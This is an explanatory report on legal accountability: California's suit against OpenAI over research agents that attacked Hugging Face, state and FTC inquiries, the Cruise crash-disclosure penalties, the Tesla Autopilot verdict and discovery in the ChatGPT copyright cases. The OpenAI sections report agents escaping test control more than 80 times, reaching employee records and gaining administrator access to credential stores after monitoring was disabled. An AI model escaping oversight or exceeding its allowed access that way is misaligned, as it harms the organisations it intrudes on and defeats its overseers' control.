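The state filed its complaint in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's nonprofit and commercial arms. The caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance provision, not SB 53.

California's nuisance law dates from 1872. A public nuisance is an activity or condition that unreasonably harms or interferes with a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as a factory that pollutes a town's air. Bonta argues that OpenAI became a public nuisance by developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards, exposing everyone who relies on a connected computer to some of the risk.

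Courts have applied public nuisance law to more than smoke and noise. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a finding that paint makers had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing its dangers, and the companies later settled for $305 million. But Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar theory about opioids in 2021, partly because it would have made manufacturers liable for almost any product. That decision doesn't bind California's courts, but Bonta still has to connect a break-in at one company, and others like it, with a danger to the general public.

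The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice can be "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the state can't name a customer who lost money. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control, while it was removing safeguards for those tests and missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped.

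This second claim looks simpler because a judge can compare a published promise with a log or an internal message without deciding how safe AI research ought to be. The state will still need to show that people would have understood the statements as promises about internal testing as well as about the products they used.

### Facts that came from OpenAI

The state makes its allegations "on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but can't vouch for them first-hand. Many of them come from OpenAI's own publications. Boone reports that Bonta relies on the October disclosure about disabled monitoring and on November research in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites other organisations that discovered agents in their systems,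 including the software package repository RubyGems, a German wiki and the Wikimedia Foundation.

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. This figure can't be compared directly with the 100 notices, because one incident may affect several organisations or none. According to the state, agents also reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses, and gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys.

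The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company made the connection itself on 20 July and then told Hugging Face. OpenAI will probably exploit the discrepancy, but the state's argument that the company missed earlier warnings doesn't depend on which company informed the other.

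OpenAI published more than the law required, and its rivals may decide to publish less after seeing those disclosures used against it. A judge can't ignore an admission for that reason, but a legislature can reduce the problem by requiring every developer to disclose the same things.

### What the state wants

California is asking for four remedies:

- an injunction ordering OpenAI to change its practices
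- abatement, which means an order to remove the danger to the public
- disgorgement, which means giving up profits made through the unlawful conduct
- civil penalties of $2,500 per violation

The total penalty depends mostly on how the court counts violations. The maximum would be $200,000 if it counted only the 80 losses of control, but $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million people who read a misleading promise. In an earlier case under California's consumer laws, Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

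Disgorgement could be hard to calculate. OpenAI never sold the research model that carried out most of the attack, so the state would have to show which profits came from unsafe testing. An injunction could matter more than either payment, because it could govern how OpenAI tests its next model.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from the company's instructions, and said OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general. In August, OpenAI had also promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of models' reasoning (Lecher, 2026, *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*).

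A judge may decide that those repairs make a broad injunction unnecessary, but they don't rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people before July. Pointing out that rivals have the same problem isn't much of a defence either, because prosecutors normally have wide discretion over whom to sue first.

Bonta repeated the accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to answer it or ask the court to reject it as legally insufficient. The case was therefore still at its first stage in early December, and the allegations were unproven.

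### Subpoenas from other states

By the time California served its subpoena, OpenAI had already received several others.

| Authority | Date in 2026 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | April | How OpenAI handles users' threats to harm themselves or others |
| New York, for a coalition of 42 states | 12 June | Advertising, user engagement, health data, children and older people, among other things |
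| Alabama | August | The Hugging Face attack and similar intrusions |
| California | 30 September | Security and risks of OpenAI's models |

Florida conducted both civil and criminal inquiries, according to giga.law's *Florida Attorney General Issues Subpoenas to OpenAI Over Threats*. The state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. PPC Land (2026) reports that the suit has ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. Like California, Florida relied on "information and belief" for everything except the defendants' public statements. Both states sued before obtaining a full set of internal documents.

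The 42-state subpoena followed eleven days later. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) calls it the broadest legal investigation that state governments had yet launched against an AI company. States can share the work of reading documents, and a company is less likely to persuade 42 attorneys general to drop a matter than to persuade one. By November, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, according to Boone.

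Alabama had also joined a coalition of 15 states that wrote to OpenAI in August to demand transparency about the hack. The states told OpenAI to stop the testing that had led to the hack until it met their conditions, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The letter had no legal force by itself. OpenAI had stopped ExploitGym before the letter arrived, and replied that it would share its technical report with the relevant authorities.

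Alabama's legal position is weaker than California's in one respect, because neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face has its headquarters in Alabama. The state must therefore connect a test conducted in California with deception or danger to people in Alabama.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

According to Duball, reports appeared on 30 September, the day Bonta's office served its subpoena, that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. The FTC generally keeps investigations confidential, so little is public about what it has asked or which practices it suspects. The reports are not evidence that the companies broke the law.

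The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Its main tool for investigating a particular suspicion is the civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena and can require documents, written answers and testimony. A company that wants the commissioners to cancel or narrow a demand must first discuss its objections with FTC staff, and it generally must file its request within 20 days of receiving the demand. The request normally becomes public, which discourages companies that want to keep the investigation private. If a company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

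OpenAI has faced a government inquiry before. In July 2023, the *Washington Post* published a 20-page demand from the FTC that asked how the company trained its models, what it did about false statements about real people, and how it had handled a security fault.

The FTC can also order companies to file special reports without suspecting them of wrongdoing. In September 2025, it sent such orders to Alphabet, Character.AI's parent company, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they tested and monitored the effects of companion chatbots on children, how they made money from users' attention, and how they enforced age limits. Asking seven companies the same questions lets officials compare the answers and notice if one company doesn't measure something that the others do.

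Special reports are better suited to studying an industry than to stopping an immediate danger. In January 2024, the FTC ordered five companies to provide information about AI partnerships, and its staff published their findings a year later. Published findings usually combine or anonymise confidential business information. Companies' answers can also lead to an investigation of a particular company.

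A company usually faces no federal fine for a first unfair or deceptive practice. The FTC more often obtains a 20-year order, and a company that breaks it can face a penalty of more than $50,000 per violation. The order's restrictions and record-keeping requirements could burden a company of OpenAI's size more than a single payment would.

### Orders to delete models

The FTC has sometimes required a company to delete both the data it should not have used and the model trained on that data. Training spreads the influence of the data across a model's weights, and removing one person's contribution afterwards is usually impractical. If the company had to delete only the original files, it would keep most of the benefit of having used them.

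The best-known early case involved Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. In 2021 the FTC alleged that the company had misled users about facial recognition and kept photographs after people deactivated their accounts. It had also used some customers' pictures to develop recognition technology that it sold to businesses. The settlement imposed no fine, but it required Everalbum to delete the photographs, the facial data it had derived from them without proper consent, and the models it had built with users' pictures.

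By then, the company had closed the app, changed its name to Paravision and introduced a newer model that it said used none of those pictures. The order barred it from using the old technology again, but hurt the company much less than it would have a year or two earlier.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that false matches led staff to follow, search or accuse innocent customers. Under a settlement in December 2023, three years after it had abandoned the system, Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It also had to delete the images and any models or algorithms developed from them, and tell outside companies that had received the material to do the same.

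Deletion works best while a company still depends on a model and holds every copy. It comes too late once others have downloaded the weights, or once the company has trained a successor on the model's outputs. An order can cover successors, but the FTC then has to establish which models descend from the forbidden one. The agency also has to rely heavily on the company's sworn statement that no copy remains. A cryptographic commitment could show that two models have different weights, but not that every old copy is gone.

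Everalbum and Rite Aid involved specialised tools. If only a small part of the training data was unlawful, a judge would probably be more reluctant to order the deletion of a general-purpose model with hundreds of millions of users. In the Hugging Face case, deletion could be harmful. OpenAI has already disabled the research model, and investigators may need it to find out why the agents behaved as they did. Keeping an encrypted copy under a court's control would make more sense.

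The FTC still has the legal authority to seek deletion, but most of its prominent orders date from 2019 to 2024, and its current leadership has taken a lighter approach to some AI cases. In December 2025, the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, saying the order unduly burdened innovation. The order concerned fake reviews, not model deletion, so its cancellation is only indirect evidence of whether the FTC would seek deletion now.

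### Can general consumer law fill the gaps?

A legislature has to predict which incidents will matter when it writes a reporting law. California's lawmakers expected deaths and billion-dollar losses, but the first big case involved hundreds of agents and no reported injuries. A ban on unfair and deceptive practices doesn't depend on such predictions. It already applied to OpenAI before the attack, as it did to other businesses such as car dealers, and investigators already knew how to enforce it.

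SB 53 can also make consumer law more useful. A deception case needs a public statement, and SB 53 makes large developers publish safety frameworks that prosecutors can compare with internal records. But a lawsuit gets information to the state more slowly than an incident report would. Bonta filed four months after the attack and still lacked a full account of the other incidents. A broader reporting duty would have given the state some of those facts within 15 days.

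Companies object that words like "unfair" don't tell them in advance what they must do. The hotel group Wyndham made this argument after hackers stole its customers' data and the FTC sued it over poor security. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2015, finding that the law gave Wyndham enough notice that its practices could be unlawful. In 2018, another appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical testing company, to maintain a reasonable security programme. The court thought the order was too vague to enforce because it didn't specify what LabMD had to do.

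The two decisions suggest that California might win under a broad rule but would need a precise injunction. An order to test models "safely" would lead to disputes over what that word requires. An order that required OpenAI to block internet access during certain tests, or to stop a test after a specified kind of alert, would be much easier to enforce. OpenAI's promises from August could serve as a first draft of such an order.

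Another objection is that the federal government should set the rules for an industry that operates nationwide. Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law, but no general federal statute does so for AI. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

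This objection is weaker against Bonta's deception claim than it would be against SB 53, because the claim relies on a rule that applies to businesses in general. It would be odd if an AI company could mislead Californians in ways that a bank or a carmaker could not. The nuisance claim is more vulnerable. If the court used it to prescribe how OpenAI trains and tests models, the result would look much like state regulation of AI, and a future federal law might override it.

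## Cruise and Tesla: disputes over crash evidence and what followed

Two older disputes over vehicle software have gone much further than California's case against OpenAI, which has barely started. In both, outsiders discovered that a company had not given them the whole record. Cruise, a robotaxi company about 79% owned by General Motors (GM), lost its California permits 22 days after a crash, while Tesla faced a jury more than six years after a fatal crash.

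### The crash in San Francisco

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour, according to the *Order of Suspension* (2023) from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. The woman survived. Cruise later told federal regulators that its software had mistaken the impact for a side collision.

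Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told officials, and Cruise published the firm's report in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. They did not interview any regulators, and they were working for the companies under scrutiny. Still, the report contains internal messages that are very damaging to Cruise.

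The messages show that Cruise knew about the dragging early. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer wrote in an internal channel that the car had driven on after stopping. At 6:28 a.m. staff received a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed the dragging. It was discussed that morning at two leadership meetings, which had 109 participants between them. In notes from a meeting to prepare for the first federal briefing, the car's second movement is described as the "biggest issue candidly".

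### What each agency saw

Cruise's staff planned to play the video, let it "speak for itself" and answer questions, but not to point out the dragging. News reports had blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident, and the company's leaders were preoccupied with showing that a human driver had caused it.

| Officials | Contact on 3 October | What they saw or heard |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor's office | 10:05 a.m. | Video with connection problems, and no mention of the dragging |
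| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety | 10:30 a.m. | Video that kept cutting out, and no mention of the dragging. Cruise sent a full copy at 1:40 p.m. |
| DMV and California Highway Patrol | 11:30 a.m. | Disputed video, and no mention of the dragging |
| California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services | About 12:30 p.m., by phone | No video, and no mention of the dragging |
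| City transport, police and fire officials | 3:30 p.m. | The full video, several times |

The DMV maintains that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees who had attended and remembered the video told Quinn Emanuel that the full version had played, though it froze at times. One agreed with the DMV. Cruise's security analysts examined the presenter's computer. They confirmed that he had the full video at the time and had shared his screen for more than 20 minutes, but they could not determine which version he had played. The meeting's agenda linked to a 12-second clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman.

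Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played or tried to play the full video, and that the officials had probably been unable to see the end of it. The firm also considered the argument over the video irrelevant, because nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging. That is a fair judgement, since an employee who saw the video freeze and knew about the dragging, the most serious fact about the accident, could easily have told the officials. There is also some evidence that two senior employees were relieved that the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging.

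A similar dispute concerns the phone call to the utilities commission. Cruise's representative recalled offering to show the video, and internal messages from before the dispute support that account. The commission's analyst swore that the representative made no such offer.

At the 3:30 p.m. meeting, the video did play properly, so city officials asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath it. Cruise's staff confirmed that it had. Two of the four employees there were seeing the full video for the first time. Three days later, *Forbes* reported the dragging, citing a local politician.

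The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and asked Cruise for the complete footage on 10 October. On 13 October, Cruise first showed the department a longer video that lacked the clearest camera angles of the dragging. DMV officials insisted on the 45-second version, and Cruise uploaded it that day.

Cruise had also left the dragging out of its written reports to NHTSA. The agency asks on its form for a description of events before, during and after a crash. The paralegal who drafted the first report said he didn't know about the dragging. Company policy required a senior lawyer to approve the report, and that lawyer had discussed the dragging that morning. The second report, on 11 October, also omitted it. Cruise first described the dragging to NHTSA in writing in a recall report on 2 November, a month after the crash and nine days after it lost its permits. It added the dragging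 to its crash report the next day.

### Four penalties

| Date | Authority | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California DMV | Immediate suspension of both driverless permits |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| 26 September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 and three years under a deferred prosecution agreement |

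The DMV said it imposed the suspension because the cars were not safe for the public and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a human safety driver.

The California Public Utilities Commission began its case against Cruise in December 2023 with the *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023). Officials accused Cruise of withholding a full account for 15 days and of misleading the public with a blog post claiming it had "proactively shared" the full video. The commission had received the video only after demanding it. Under the commission's rules, a company can be at fault for leaving out an essential fact even if it didn't mean to mislead anyone.

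The size of the penalty depended on which provision applied. One allowed $7,500 a day, or $112,500 for 15 days. Another allowed up to $100,000 per offence and counted each day as a new offence, for a maximum of $1.5 million, which Fortune (2024) reported as a possible fine. Cruise offered $75,000 and asked for mediation. The judge refused, noting that Cruise was the only party to the case and would be "negotiating against and with itself". Cruise then raised its offer to $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) describes as the maximum the commission could impose.

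San Francisco's transport agency had asked the commission to run its own investigation. The commission declined and relied on the report Cruise had paid for, according to SFist (2024).

NHTSA's *Consent Order* required Cruise to review its old crash reports, and the company added missing details to four of them. Every 90 days, Cruise had to report how many vehicles it operated and how far they had travelled in each postcode, as well as software updates, known traffic violations and the benchmarks it used to judge safety. It also had to meet the agency every quarter.

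Prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise entered a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold off on pursuing the charge while the company meets certain conditions. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise accepted responsibility for the charge and agreed to cooperate, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year.

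That admission partly conflicts with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, ten months earlier, that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. The conflict is only partial because prosecutors accepted that technical problems had kept NHTSA from seeing the dragging during the video call, and the charge concerned the written report that followed. But the utilities commission had already closed its case before the admission, relying on the more favourable account. A regulator that doesn't do its own investigation risks adopting the company's view of the company's motives, even when the company's lawyers have been thorough.

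### What GM decided for itself

The suspension stopped Cruise's driverless service only in California. Within days, Cruise voluntarily paused its driverless cars everywhere else, and in November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It cut 24% of its staff in December, and eleven employees who had some part in the regulatory briefings left. Cruise reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*.

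GM announced on 10 December 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. No regulator had ordered Cruise to close. Mathews (2024) reported that the decision surprised observers because GM's executives had promised for more than a year that the cars would return. Cruise was already resuming operations, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*.

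The fines were too small to explain GM's decision. GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year by withdrawing, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development*. The three payments to public bodies total about $2.1 million, less than one day of those savings. The suspension probably mattered much more, because it kept Cruise's driverless cars off the streets of its home city while Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, kept operating there. But Cruise was also losing a great deal of money, and GM might have given up on it anyway.

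### A permit the state can suspend

The DMV could act within 22 days because Cruise needed its permission to operate, so the department didn't have to prove its case to a judge first. Cruise had five days to ask for a hearing, and the DMV would have had to hold one within 21 days of the request, but the suspension would have stayed in force in the meantime. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise had to satisfy the department that it had corrected the faults, so delay hurt the company rather than the state.

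This power can also do harm, because an agency that acts on incomplete evidence may shut down a business for weeks before anyone hears its side. That risk was small in Cruise's case, because the car's second movement was on video and the company didn't dispute it.

By contrast, the DMV needed a full hearing to suspend Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. It sought the suspension in 2022, accusing Tesla of misleading customers by using the name "Autopilot" for a system that steers and controls speed but needs an attentive driver. The DMV won in December 2025 but gave Tesla time to comply, and in February 2026 it dropped the threatened suspension because Tesla had changed its marketing.

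General AI models mostly don't need a permit that a regulator could revoke. A US developer can release a chatbot without asking anybody, and a regulator that wants it withdrawn usually has to go to court. Enforcement would also be harder because outsiders can't see whether a company is still running a model on its own servers, whereas anyone can see whether a driverless car is on the street.

### Benavides v. Tesla

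On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was seriously injured.

Her family and Angulo settled with McGee and sued Tesla. They argued that Autopilot was defective because Tesla let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. To show what the system had detected before the crash, they needed a file of video and data from the car's sensors and controls, which the car had assembled at the moment of impact. Tesla told them it could not find this file.

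In August 2025, the *Washington Post* reconstructed what had happened to the file. The car had sent it to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. A Florida police investigator had taken the car's computer to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. Years later, the plaintiffs obtained the computer, and a forensic expert working with an independent hacker recovered the data from its memory. They also found a record that Tesla had received the file. Tesla then located the copy on its servers.

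Tesla's lawyers acknowledged handling the data clumsily but denied hiding anything on purpose. Although a large company can lose track of a single file, the plaintiffs had asked for this one repeatedly, and Tesla found it only after they could show that Tesla had received it.

The plaintiffs used the recovered data to argue that the car had detected the parked vehicle and a person near it, but had not warned McGee to take over. On 1 August 2025, after a three-week trial in Miami, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It put the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million and added $200 million to punish Tesla:

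0.33 × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million

Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

Tesla argues that McGee alone caused the crash. McGee was speeding, had a foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and wasn't looking at the road. McGee had accepted responsibility for driving the car. Tesla also argues that no car made in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that holding manufacturers liable for drivers like McGee would discourage them from adding safety features.

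Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that the plaintiffs had prejudiced the jury by suggesting that Tesla had hidden data, even though they had the data by the time of the trial. The objection has some merit, because the jury had to decide whether the car was defective, not whether Tesla had behaved well in the litigation. But the plaintiffs had to explain why such important evidence had emerged so late.

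Bloom refused Tesla's request in February 2026. Tesla had said after the verdict that it would appeal, so the verdict stands unless the federal appeals court in Atlanta changes it. Tesla also maintains that a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its own share of the $129 million in losses, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. The plaintiffs say the limit is three times the full $129 million, which is well above the $200 million punitive award.

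### Crash reports the law requires

When McGee crashed, Tesla had no general duty to report it to the federal government. NHTSA created one in June 2021 with its Standing General Order, which covers self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot. A company must report a crash on a public road, regardless of fault, if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact and the crash meets certain conditions. Each day without a required report counts as a separate violation.

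NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025. Companies used to have one day to report the most serious crashes and had to send an update on the tenth day. They now have five days to report crashes in which, for example, somebody dies or goes to hospital, or the car hits a pedestrian. They report less serious crashes of self-driving cars once a month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000.

A five-day deadline gives a company more time to find out what happened. Cruise's first report might have been better if the paralegal had spoken to the engineers. But lack of time doesn't explain the second report, which Cruise filed more than a week after the engineers had explained the dragging to its leaders. The disadvantage is that NHTSA may hear about a dangerous fault four days later, while other cars with the same software are still on the road.

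NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company can ask it to keep three parts confidential as business information:

- the version of the driving system
- whether the car was in conditions that the system was designed for
- the written account of the crash

The third is the written account of the crash, where Cruise left out the dragging. When a company withholds this account from the public, NHTSA can still read it, but journalists, witnesses and injured people can't compare it with what they know. Tesla withheld these accounts for its robotaxi crashes in 2025, while the public could read Waymo's.

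The reports depend on the company's own records. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because the company had submitted many reports several months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Companies whose cars send them data automatically also learn of more crashes than companies that rely on customer complaints, so the number of reported crashes is a poor way to compare their safety.

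Even with these gaps, the order requires companies to report far more than most AI developers must. It covers crashes without injuries, whereas California generally requires developers to report incidents with frontier models only when they involve a death, an injury or very large losses.

### Speed, cost and luck

| | Cruise's permit | Benavides v. Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the crash to the main consequence | 22 days | Six years and three months |
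| Who had to obtain the evidence | Public agencies | The injured man and the dead woman's family |
| Money | About $2.1 million in public penalties | About $243 million to the plaintiffs, if it survives an appeal |
| Effect on the product | Driverless service stopped at once | No order to change or withdraw Autopilot |

The DMV needed little more than a few meetings and a 45-second video, while the Miami case took years of work by lawyers and technical experts that might have produced nothing. Few injured people could start such a case unless a law firm agreed to cover the cost in return for a share of any award. The lawsuit led to a far larger payment and a public examination of the product's design, which the DMV did not carry out. But people who bought a Tesla between 2019 and 2025 did not have that evidence when they made their decision.

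Luck played some part in the Cruise case. The DMV might have learned of the dragging later if the video had also failed at the city's meeting, or if officials there had not shared what they saw. It would probably have found out anyway, because NHTSA had the full video within 17 hours of the crash and firefighters had lifted the car off the woman. To keep the dragging hidden, Cruise would have had to mislead several agencies that talked to one another.

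The plaintiffs in the Tesla case depended much more on luck. The only known trace of the file outside the company was in the memory of a wrecked car's computer. The data had to survive for years, and the plaintiffs had to find somebody who could read it. A preservation order, like the one a court later issued for OpenAI's chat logs, could have stopped Tesla from deleting its copy, but it wouldn't have revealed that the copy existed.

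## The copyright cases against OpenAI and Anthropic: evidence by court order

The newspapers and authors suing OpenAI in New York wanted to search the company's training data and a share of the tens of billions of ChatGPT conversations it had kept, far more material than the one file the plaintiffs in the Tesla case spent years looking for. As far as the public knows, no auditor had examined the training data or the conversations.

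The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft on 27 December 2023 for copying millions of articles to build ChatGPT. Other publishers and authors brought similar cases, and the courts combined 16 of them before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles the disputes over evidence.

OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a rule in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. The plaintiffs had got ChatGPT to reproduce articles before they sued, but OpenAI replied that the plaintiffs had manipulated their prompts to force this result. The plaintiffs needed OpenAI's records to learn what happens when ordinary people use ChatGPT.

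### A room in San Francisco

In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently. Wang agreed to the company's proposal for a "sandbox", a tightly controlled room in San Francisco where the plaintiffs' experts could run searches on laptops that OpenAI provided.

The news organisations, known in the case as the News Plaintiffs (2026), later complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They also said OpenAI's engineers had erased the plaintiffs' programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says instead that the Times had asked for a change to the machine's settings, that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that the Times only had to rerun its searches.

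From the inspection, the news organisations' experts concluded that OpenAI had used 6.3 million of the about 10.8 million works in the suit for training, PPC Land reports from OpenAI's court filing. The Times and the Daily News group now want a ruling only on works that closely match OpenAI's copy, meaning that at least 80% of an article's three-word sequences appear in the copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words.

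Output tests would have found only a small part of this. Experts for three of the plaintiff groups sent OpenAI's models more than 250 million prompts designed to draw out copied text. According to OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), they recovered parts of less than 2.6% of those groups' works. OpenAI fairly presents this as evidence that its models rarely reproduce articles, but it also shows that a model's answers can reveal little about its training data.

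### The order to stop deleting chats

OpenAI normally erases a conversation within about 30 days of a user deleting it. The Times asked the company in January 2024 to preserve ChatGPT's outputs, and a year later the plaintiffs asked for a court order. They worried that people who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall might be especially likely to delete the conversation, which would make the remaining logs unrepresentative. OpenAI replied that it had no way to preserve only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work.

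On 13 May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to stop deleting output logs and to store separately any it would normally have deleted. Days later she refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. OpenAI objected that it now had to keep conversations its users had chosen to delete, although those users had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

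In October Wang ended OpenAI's general duty to keep logs, effective 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved under the order, and any new logs from accounts the plaintiffs had identified.

The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI never fully complied. They say it destroyed billions of conversations after the Times sued, made tens of billions more unsearchable by compressing them, and kept deleting logs after the May order. Much of the testimony they cite for this is redacted.

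### The fight over 20 million conversations

The plaintiffs first asked for 1.4 billion conversations and then, in July 2025, for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, dating from December 2022 to November 2024, with personal details removed. The Decoder reported that OpenAI cited the computer scientist Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick, who considered a sample of that size statistically valid. The plaintiffs accepted the offer but reserved the right to ask for more.

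In October OpenAI changed its position. It proposed to search the 20 million conversations itself and hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' works, arguing that 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. On 7 November Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample.

Wang found that conversations reproducing the plaintiffs' text were relevant to their claims, and that the other conversations were relevant to OpenAI's defences. A fair use defence depends partly on whether people use ChatGPT instead of reading the news, and conversations can be evidence of that even if they contain no copied text. She considered the request proportionate because OpenAI had kept tens of billions of logs. She accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but thought that the reduced sample, the removal of personal details and the existing protective order were enough to protect them.

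OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and when she refused, it took its objections to Stein. It argued that she should have chosen the less intrusive option, relying on a 2010 appeal decision about wiretapped phone calls. It also objected that she had given weight to Anthropic's willingness to hand over five million conversations in another case.

Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. He distinguished ChatGPT's users, who had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, from people whose calls had been secretly recorded. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a judge to order the least burdensome discovery possible, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. He had to decide only whether Wang's rulings were "clearly erroneous" or "contrary to law", not whether he would have made the same choice. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*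 quotes his statement of this standard.

### What a random sample can measure

Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 reproduces a plaintiff's text. A random sample of 20 million should then contain about 2,000 such conversations. If a sample contains k matches, the 95% margin of error on the estimated rate, as a share of that rate, is roughly

1.96 / √k

For 2,000 matches this is about 4%. The margin depends on the number of matches, so rarer copying needs a larger sample.

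| True rate of copying | Expected matches in 20 million | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | 4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 200 | 14% |
| 1 in a million | 20 | 44% |

The plaintiffs couldn't calculate a rate from a folder of matches alone, because they would also need the number of conversations searched. Under OpenAI's October proposal, they would have known that the matches came from 20 million conversations, but they would have had to trust that OpenAI's search had found them all. A search for exact wording, for example, misses a paragraph in which a few words have changed. With the whole sample, each side could run its own search and challenge the other's.

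Both sides did so. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions, a rate of 1.2 per million. The plaintiffs' experts reported similar or lower rates, including 1.1 per million for the Times and the Daily News group. The longest passages were 29 and 43 words long. OpenAI told the court that the rate for the authors' books was at most 0.7 per million, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026).

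With only 24 matches, sampling error alone means the rate could plausibly be from about 0.8 to 1.8 per million, but even the top of that range is far below one in 10,000. At 1.2 per million, 20 billion ChatGPT conversations would still include about 24,000 reproductions. The count excludes close paraphrases, which the plaintiffs consider part of the harm.

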